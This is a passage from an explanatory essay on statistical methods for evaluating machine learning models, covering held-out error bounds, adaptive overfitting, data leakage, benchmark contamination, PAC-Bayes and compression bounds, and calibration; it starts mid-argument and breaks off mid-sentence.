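Langford's example is a weather rule that always predicts "not rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation between 30% and 47%. Only the exact calculation excludes 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The difference grows as errors become rarer. For 100 errors in 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's upper bound at 95% confidence is 2.2% and the exact one is about 1.2%.

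If the model makes no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives a p slightly below ln(1/δ)/n. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. If a model makes no errors in 1,000 cases, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.3%, whereas Hoeffding's bound gives only 3.9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. Showing an error rate below one in a million this way would take about three million cases without an error, so claims about very rare failures usually need other evidence.

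Many people instead calculate error bars from the normal distribution, as the measured error rate plus or minus two standard errors. Langford objects that this method fails when the measured error rate is near zero, as a good model's should be. If a model makes no errors on the test, the estimated standard error is zero, so the method gives an error rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even if the test had only ten cases.

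### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the model stays fixed and that the test cases are independent, correctly labeled, and drawn from the population in which people will use the model. Langford calls independent sampling from that population the only unverifiable assumption in his theory, and says that all the results depend on it. His weather example satisfies it only roughly, since tomorrow's weather resembles today's.

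Wrong labels are the simplest failure to quantify. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the measured error rate can differ from the true one by as much as η in either direction, and a larger test set labelled the same way doesn't reduce this possible gap. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figure is several times the sampling margin for a test of 10,000 cases.

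### Using one test set many times

A team that tries 1,000 models on one test set and reports the best score has selected partly for luck. If the team fixed all 1,000 models before looking at any results, the tester can correct for this by dividing δ by 1,000. This keeps the chance of even one misleading score below 5%, and it widens the margin for 10,000 cases only from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

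When earlier test results influence which model the team tries next, the model depends on the test set and is no longer fixed in the sense the proof requires. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how severe it can be with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation of chance variation in each, then let up to 500 of them vote on the label.

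No classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the filter by chance alone. Each is only very weakly related to the held-out labels, but these relationships all favor the classifier, so combining the attributes' votes raises its score. Someone who applied the held-out bound to that score would have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the true accuracy was at least 61%.

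Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data, and a program called Thresholdout answers questions about them:

- If a model's score on the training data is close to its score on the held-out data, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

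The answers contain too little information about individual held-out cases for the analyst to tailor a model to those cases. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst's models don't overfit the training data too often. In the coin-toss experiment, the program's reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But they ran the program with looser settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method rather than the exact guarantee.

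A series of 100 yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so it can lead the analyst to at most 2¹⁰⁰ different models. The correction used for 1,000 models therefore applies here too, and for 10,000 cases it gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. That margin is large, but it holds however the analyst uses the answers.

### The ImageNet replication

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that adaptive overfitting had greatly inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny images in ten classes. They took photographs from the same sources and period, reused the original labelling instructions, and ran a decade's worth of models on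 the new test sets.

Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Chance can't explain that drop, because 10,000 new images give a margin of error of about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts: chance variation in the new sample, adaptation of the models to the old test set, and a difference between the old and new image populations. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most past test results to learn from, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the oldest method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the newest fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.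 The ranking of the models hardly changed on either dataset.

The remaining possible explanation for the fall in accuracy was a difference between the old and new images. ImageNet's creators had shown each photograph to several workers and kept those that most workers matched to the label. Recht and colleagues tried to match the new images to the old on this selection frequency, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself had made the new test harder. An ordinary photograph that scored well with about ten workers had often done so by chance, so it appeared to match the old images but would tend to score lower if more workers saw it. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point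 fall unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a third replication, which used handwritten digits from the original MNIST collection that hardly anyone had tested on. Again, the models that did better on the old test did better on the new one.

Ten years of reuse did far less damage than the coin-toss experiment might suggest. This is probably because Dwork and colleagues' analyst consulted the held-out data about each of 10,000 attributes, while people who design image classifiers mostly see one overall score per model and don't choose what to try from that score alone. The replication is good evidence that a much-used test set can still be used to rank models. It also shows how much a small violation of the "same population" assumption can matter. Careful researchers tried to reproduce a population of photographs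 and missed slightly, and the best model's measured error rate rose from 17% to 28%.

### Leakage

Information about the test cases can also get into a model by accident. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a false relationship between the inputs and the answer that comes from data collection, sampling or preparation. The relationship won't exist when people use the model, so the test score is usually too high.

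They distinguish eight types, from having no separate test set at all to subtle faults in sampling. In one study of tissue samples, images of the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, although the model was meant to make predictions about new patients. Another study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. A third left borderline cases of autism, the hardest ones, out of its test set. Each of these models could have passed a test that looked properly held out.

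Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields in which other researchers had found such errors, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on their project site, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In law, a review of 171 papers found pitfalls in 156. The list only includes fields where somebody looked and found problems, so these counts don't give an error rate for science as a whole. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate. This is plausible because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. A paper on the list may still have reached a true conclusion, but without a valid test to support it.

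Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies that predict civil wars to see how correcting the errors would change the results. They found 12 studies with complete code and a proper split between training and test data. Four contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of the studies and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

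The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) examines one of the four in detail. Muchlinski and colleagues had reported in 2016 that a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Their data had gaps, which they filled with estimates (imputation). But they filled in the training and test data together, so information could pass between them. This would have mattered little if only a few values were missing, but over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no recorded value for any test case. The model was therefore making its predictions mostly from imputed values. When Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the missing values from the training data alone, the random forest did no better than logistic regression. They add that a test set with 95%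 of its values missing is a poor one even without leakage.

Nobody could have found any of these four errors by reading the papers, since the 2016 paper didn't mention how much was missing. Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to answer 21 questions about how they separated the data, whether each input would be available at the time of prediction, and which population the test cases represent. They concede that wrong answers could falsely reassure reviewers and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

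### Test questions in the training data

Language models are trained on a large part of the public web, which also contains public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, often with their answers. If a benchmark's questions were in the training text, the test isn't held out, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out because the training text is too large to read and its owners rarely publish it. Developers search it for passages that match test questions, but a search for matching words can miss paraphrases and translations.

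People with only black-box access to a model can still look for signs of memorisation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, and asked them to continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so 3.8% of the time. On problems that first appeared after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate was zero.

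The finding explained other researchers' reports that Qwen models got better at MATH-500 after further training with random or even wrong rewards. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated such training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports a similar check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. Models had to name the file containing a fault from its description alone, without a list of files. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of that difference may come from general familiarity with famous software projects, which would also be useful in real work. The test can't separate that familiarity from memory of the benchmark.

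Contamination makes a score unreliable as an estimate, but the model may still have the ability being tested. The direct way to find out is to write new questions of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest models at the time scored almost the same.

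### Tests whose answers nobody has yet

Leakage and contamination can occur only if the test answers were available when the model was built. Organisers of prediction contests avoid this by withholding the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such contests to scientists because impartial outsiders prepare the data and do the scoring, but they note that entrants tend to focus on the one score on the public leaderboard and neglect everything else. Letting entrants consult the leaderboard repeatedly also reintroduces adaptive overfitting. If a language model runs on its developer's computers, testers have to send the developer their questions, so a secret test may not stay secret after its first use.

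Testing on questions that nobody can answer yet is safer still. In *MathArena: Evaluating LLMs on Uncontaminated Math Competitions* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues run language models on mathematics competition problems as soon as the organisers release them. By comparing scores across competitions, they found strong signs that models had already seen the problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

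The best-known blind test of a black-box model is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which John Moult and colleagues started in 1994 to find out whether anyone could compute a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades the only dependable way to find that shape was to measure it, often over months or years. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, or will soon measure, and release only the amino acid sequences. Teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements without knowing which team made which prediction.

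The main score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of the predicted chain that lies within a small distance of its measured position, averaged over four cutoff distances. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4. Moult had informally regarded about 90 as competitive with laboratory methods. Jumper and colleagues, who built the network, reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

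The assessors didn't need to know how the network worked. The developers couldn't have tuned the network to the answers, even by accident, or chosen which proteins to report.

CASP gives a less precise answer to how often AlphaFold is right on proteins in general. The comparison covered 87 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold more or less separately. Even if these were independent random draws, the held-out bound would leave a margin of 13 percentage points around any success rate. They weren't random, because they came from proteins that some laboratory had wanted to measure and had managed to. Proteins that are hard to measure, including ones without a stable shape, had little chance of being included. Jumper and colleagues therefore also tested the network on structures that entered the public database after the cut-off date of its training data, and it was highly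 accurate there too. That test had far more cases than CASP but wasn't blind, because the answers were already public, so the two together are more convincing than either alone.

### What one average hides

Even when the error rate for the whole population is valid, the rate for one group can be much higher. In the earlier example, the model misread 30 out of 100 children's scans, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of about 38% on the children's error rate. The 3/n rule applies to each group separately, with n counting only the cases from that group. If a test includes 60 patients over 80 and the model makes no errors on them, its true error rate for that age group could still be 5%. Checking many groups requires more data, since a tester who sets twenty separate 95% bounds should expect about one of them to fail. For all twenty to hold at once with 95% confidence, the 3 in the rule has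 to become a 6.

An average also counts all errors equally unless someone weights them differently. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer. One model misses 10 of the cancers and raises 90 false alarms, and another misses 90 and raises 10. Both have an error rate of 1%, as does a model that classifies everyone as healthy. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the average loss per person is 0.11 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

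Weighting the errors weakens the bound, because Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With losses up to 100, the margin is 1.2 instead of 0.012, which is more than the difference between the two models' average losses. Bounding each kind of error separately works better here. Among the 100 people with cancer, one model misses 10, which gives an exact binomial upper bound of about 16% on its miss rate. The other misses 90, which gives a lower bound of about 84%, so the first model is clearly the better choice.

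When the outcome is rare, the precision of a test depends on how many cancers or wars the test set contains, not on its total size. Kapoor and Narayanan examined a model of civil war that had scored an AUC of 0.85, apparently better than its rivals. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead could easily have been due to chance. Nine of the 12 studies they reviewed gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

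Dependence between cases has a similar effect, because dependent cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Reading tests for language models often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. If each passage has m questions and ρ is the correlation between the results for two questions on the same passage, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. With 1,000 questions, ten to a passage, and a correlation of 0.3, the test is as informative as about 270 independent questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends computing standard errors by passage rather than by question, and found that this more than tripled them on some popular benchmarks.

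Miller also shows how to compare two models more precisely. If both answer the same questions, they tend to get the same ones wrong, and subtracting one model's results from the other's, question by question, cancels the variation they share. Suppose one model gets 80% of 1,000 independent questions right and another gets 77%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, which is within the range Miller found for leading models, the same difference is 2.3 standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

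Langford's objection to the normal distribution has come up again because some of the hardest benchmarks are very small. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are too narrow on small test sets, because the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using the normal distribution only for large ones. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for instance, has 30 problems a year across its two papers. If a model solves all 30, the usual method gives an error bar of zero. The exact bound allows a true error rate of up to 9.5%, if we are willing to treat the problems as independent draws from a larger population of similar problems.

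## Error bounds computed from the training data

When labelled cases are scarce, as they are for a rare disease, holding some back for testing takes away data needed for training. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to bound a model's true error rate using only the cases it was trained on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases is no higher than this bound. If the bound were close to the true error rate, a developer could train on every available case and still have a guarantee.

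The bound has to allow for all the models that training could have chosen from the same data. Among a million classifiers that guess at random, the best will almost certainly get more than 70 out of 100 training cases right, although its true error rate is 50%.

### Counting the possible models

The correction for trying many models on one test set works here too. If training could have produced any of M models, dividing δ by M gives

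R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)),

where R̂(f) is now the error rate on the n training cases. The bound holds for all M models at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, start from this formula and tighten it with proofs that a network makes no errors in some region of inputs.

Computers often store each parameter in 32 bits, so a network with p parameters has at most 2³²ᵖ versions. For a network with 522 parameters and 60,000 training cases, the margin is 31 percentage points. For one with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training cases, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1,900% on the true error rate. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

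Counting models is crude because many of them behave almost identically. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with the capacity of the model class, a measure of how flexibly the class can fit data. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate a set of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a class has a guarantee that works for every population only if its capacity is finite, and that a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. A class with few parameters can still have infinite capacity, as the curves sin(αx) do with their single parameter α.

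For neural networks, though, capacity does grow with the number of parameters. Nagarajan gives the standard margin as roughly √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training cases. This margin is vacuous once p reaches n, and modern networks often have millions more parameters than training cases.

### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether training reaches only a small, simple part of the functions a network can represent, which would mean that its effective capacity is low. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A network with 1.65 million parameters still matched the random labels on 100% of the training images. It scored 9.8% on the test images, no better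 than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% on the training images and 85.8% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same network and the same number of training cases, and both reached zero training error. A bound that depends only on these three things must have the same value for both runs. To hold for the run with random labels, where the true error rate is 90%, that value must be at least 90%. The bound is therefore useless for the network trained on true labels, which was wrong only 14% of the time.

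The experiment is consistent with the theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee covering every population, and real photographs with correct labels are one population. But the experiment did show that a useful bound must depend on what the model learned from its particular training data. Some researchers based bounds on the size of the trained weights. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, calculated a recent bound of this type for a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an error bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. Nagarajan found that many such measures don't reflect that networks generalise better with more training data.

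### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds have done better. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their margin depends on how far training moved the network from a starting guess, not on how many models the network could have represented. The ingredients are as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior Q₀, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the parameters. A common choice is a normal distribution around each weight's random starting value.
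2. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior Q, usually centred on the trained weights. Despite the name, nobody has to derive it by Bayes's rule.
3. The bound applies to a randomised classifier that draws fresh weights from Q for each case. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are its average true and training error rates.
4. The KL divergence, KL(Q‖Q₀), is the average under Q of ln(Q(w)/Q₀(w)), where w is a setting of the weights. It is zero if training changed nothing. If every weight has standard deviation σ in both distributions, it equals the sum of the squared movements of the weights, divided by 2σ². A larger σ makes the divergence smaller, but it also adds noise to the weights and so tends to raise the training error.

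The same kind of divergence, written in small letters, compares two error rates: kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, credit this form to Langford and Seeger, with a later improvement by Maurer. The proof starts from a single fixed model, for which e^(n·kl(R̂‖R)) averages at most 2√n over possible samples. Since the developer chose Q₀ without the data, the same limit holds when this quantity is also averaged over models drawn from Q₀. For a random sample, the average over models therefore exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. To move from Q₀ to Q, the proof uses the fact that the average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖Q₀)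 plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under Q₀. Applying this to n·kl(R̂‖R) and dividing by n gives the bound, because the kl of two averages is never more than the average kl.

Suppose n = 60,000, the divergence is 5,000, the training error is 2% and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is then (5,000 + 9.2)/60,000 = 0.0835. The largest true error rate p for which kl(0.02‖p) is at most 0.0835 is about 13%. For the same error rate on 10,000 held-out cases, the bound was 3.2%, or just over 2.2% by the exact calculation. For the PAC-Bayes bound to reach 3.2%, the divergence would have to fall to about 150.

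A divergence can also be read as the length of a model's description. If the developer fixes a code for models in advance and gives a model with an L-bit description a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, the model's divergence is L ln 2. A divergence of 5,000 then corresponds to a description of about 900 bytes, and a divergence of 150 to one of about 27 bytes. Compression bounds use this idea to cover a single compressed network instead of a randomised one.

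Error bounds for networks trained on the MNIST digits have tightened considerably, according to figures collected by Göring, Zhang and colleagues in *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026). In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of about 17% for a randomised network with a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, others had obtained a bound of 2.3% for a randomised network with a test error of 1.4%. But the choice of prior still matters greatly for large networks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares two bounds for an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters and a test error of 0.82%. The usual bound, which uses distributions over weights, is 947%, while one that uses distributions over possible data sources is 8.8%.

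In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues obtained the best guarantees yet for language models with a billion parameters by finding a shorter code for them. A "student" model generates candidate passages for its own training, and a "teacher" model trained on real text picks among them. Anyone with the student's starting parameters, the seed of the random number generator and the list of picks can rebuild the student exactly, so the list serves as its code. Recording a pick takes very few bits when the teacher's and student's predictions are already similar. When Qiu and colleagues balanced model size and data for the available computing power, the code took about one bit per parameter, and the bound, which applies to the student but not the teacher, tightened as the models grew.

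Developers can also reduce the divergence by training the prior on part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. García-Pérez and colleagues object that on CIFAR-10 this is just a train-test split with extra steps, because the posterior barely differs from the prior and is no more accurate. Bazinet and colleagues' results support this objection. When they trained priors on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the divergence was only 1.6.

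### Bounding a network through a second model

Most of these bounds cover a randomised or compressed version of a network, while users run the original. Bazinet and colleagues get around this with a surrogate, a simpler model h that has a good bound of its own. The target network f can err only where h errs or where the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x)).

Measuring disagreement requires inputs but no labels. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation and 20% of the remainder to measure disagreement. They assume that cases are drawn independently from one population, but they assume nothing about the target's architecture or training. The method can also compare a model with a compressed copy of itself. For two small language models that classify product reviews, it gave an upper bound of about 2 percentage points on the difference in error rate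 between the original and a 4-bit version.

The sum's weakness is that it counts a case twice if the surrogate is wrong and the target is right. On CIFAR-10, the target's test error was under 6%, but a compressed surrogate had an error bound of 20%, and disagreement added another 15 points. The best surrogate learned from a random subset of the training data. Its bound came from its errors on the cases left out, so that part of the sum is a test-set bound, as Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge.

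Göring and colleagues use the network's own internal representation, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the output layer. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. A nearest-neighbour rule then gives each case in the fifth part the majority label among the training cases with the most similar representations. The bound adds up three rates, each with a margin for chance:

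- how often the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on the fifth part,
- how often it disagrees with the network trained on the other four, and
- how often that network disagrees with the final one, which trained on all five parts.

The last rate requires new unlabelled inputs, and Göring and colleagues used the images from the standard test sets. The final network can therefore learn from every labelled training case, but the method requires five extra training runs. It also assumes that the data are drawn independently from one population.

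| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate from a random subset | 1.8% (0.5%) | 17.4% (5.8%) | – |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% (0.5%) | 35.1% (5.8%) | – |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% (0.5%) | 28.1% (5.8%) | – |
| Learned representation | 2.6% (0.6%) | 12.4% (4.3%) | 44.6% (19.4%) |

The figures in brackets are the target networks' measured test errors. The surrogate bounds hold with 99% confidence and the representation bounds with 95%. For comparison, the 10,000 standard CIFAR-10 test images give a 99% bound of about 7.4% for the network with a 5.8% test error.

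Göring and colleagues also report an error bound of 23.1% on ImageNet, using a representation learned beforehand from other images. This is an ordinary held-out bound for a nearest-neighbour classifier, computed from about 10,000 labelled images. Even for the networks they trained themselves, they could have obtained a tighter bound by measuring the first network's errors directly on the fifth part, which has labels. Deriving the bound through nearest neighbours is useful mainly for explaining the error rate.

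### Bounds from certified training

Algorithmic stability means that replacing one training case could barely change a network's loss on any other case. A stable network can't have depended much on memorising individual cases, and its average loss on training cases should be close to its average loss on new ones. Proving stability used to require assumptions, such as a smooth loss function, that real networks often violate. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) checks it by computer instead. The program follows training step by step and computes a range for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached if up to k training cases had been different.

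One version of the method sets no data aside but has to consider the worst possible input. A less pessimistic version averages over a separate validation sample. Both assume independent draws and a finite range of possible losses, which the program has to establish. On MNIST, ImageNet and a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier guaranteed bounds. They remain loose for deep networks because the ranges widen from layer to layer. For the tweets, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained only a classifier on top of a language model's fixed output. The main result also bounds only the average gap over all the training sets that could have been drawn. Users need a bound for the network trained on one particular set, and the available one is looser.

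### What these bounds add to a held-out test

With plenty of labelled data, a held-out test gives a tighter bound than the training data does, with less work. Training-data bounds are more useful when data are scarce. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) removed up to 98% of the cases from four datasets and compared PAC-Bayes bounds with bounds from a 10% test set. On the smallest remaining sets, of 92 and 75 cases, the test-set bounds on error were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds were below 20% and 50% respectively.

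The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, because a tenth of 92 cases is only nine, and even a perfect score on nine cases gives an error bound of 31% at the confidence level they used. Their PAC-Bayes method also withheld at least a fifth of the cases from the prior and calculated the bound on those. Its advantage was that the posterior could still learn from them. Foong and colleagues, working with artificial data, had found that PAC-Bayes bounds could at best match test-set bounds. A better way of splitting the data may give much of the same benefit. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) describes a method that trains one set of classifiers on each part of the data and tests it on the other, so that every case is used for both training and testing.

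The other possible benefit is an explanation of why a network does well on new cases, which a held-out bound doesn't provide. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) illustrates this with adaptors, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a language model to a task. If a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor have the same held-out error, they get the same held-out bound but different PAC-Bayes bounds. Qiu and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, the larger ones had much shorter codes, which likewise suggests why adding parameters needn't cause overfitting.

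Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that appeal to simplicity. How simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it, and the classical guarantees apply equally to a small class made up entirely of complicated models. I think this objection is weaker against compression bounds, which come with a theorem. But the theorem gives a tighter bound when the developer has chosen, before seeing the data, a code in which good models happen to be short. Why such a code suits photographs or English text remains unexplained.

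Göring and colleagues found more direct evidence in an experiment on photographs of house numbers. They added a penalty during training that pushed apart the networks' representations of images with the same label. The networks still got nearly all the training images right, but their test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that grouping similar cases together matters for generalisation, at least in those networks.

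All these bounds rest on the same i.i.d. assumption as a held-out test, and in practice the assumption can be harder to satisfy for the bounds. A hospital that buys a model can test it on cases from its own patients, but a bound calculated from the training data applies to the population those data came from, which may be another hospital's patients from ten years earlier. The buyer usually can't recalculate the bound without the developer's data. Göring and colleagues say that their method extends to distribution shift because it also gives a bound of 43% on ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' newer test set. But they used labelled ImageNet-V2 images both to build the classifier and to test it, so no guarantee carried over from the old images to the new ones.

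## Calibration and prediction sets

A held-out test can show that a diagnostic model misreads 10% of scans, but a doctor looking at one scan wants to know whether the model has misread it. Many models give a probability with each answer, which can help. Suppose most of the errors are on blurred scans, and the model gives its answers a probability of 60% there and 99% elsewhere. A hospital can then send the blurred scans to a radiologist and accept the rest. But it first needs to check that the stated probabilities are about right, which it can do without looking inside the model, by comparing them with the true diagnoses.

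### Checking stated probabilities

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this for a classifier as

Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Like the true error rate, calibration depends on the population. A model can be calibrated for one hospital's patients and not for another's.

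Suppose a model forecasts rain on 400 days and uses only three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% | 5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequencies against the stated probabilities, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is (200 × 5 + 100 × 0 + 100 × 10)/400 = 5 percentage points, or 0.05. Most models give many different probabilities, so testers first sort the cases into bins, such as all those between 70% and 80%, and compare each bin's average stated probability with its observed frequency.

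It rained on 170 of the 400 days, or 42.5%. A forecaster who said 42.5% every day would have had an ECE of zero, but those forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The model in the table is less well calibrated but much more useful for that decision.

### Scores that also reward informative forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes both qualities into account. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score for stating q is

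p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called proper. The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

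The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.2125, better than the 0.244 for forecasting 42.5% every day. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into parts. The 0.244 reflects how uncertain rain is overall. Separating wetter days from drier ones lowers the model's score by 0.036, and miscalibration raises it by only 0.004. Forecasting 25% and 70% instead of 20% and 80% would remove that 0.004 if the frequencies stayed the same.

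For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, a model can give a whole probability distribution. Let F(z) be the stated probability that the temperature will be at most z. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of these statements over every threshold z:

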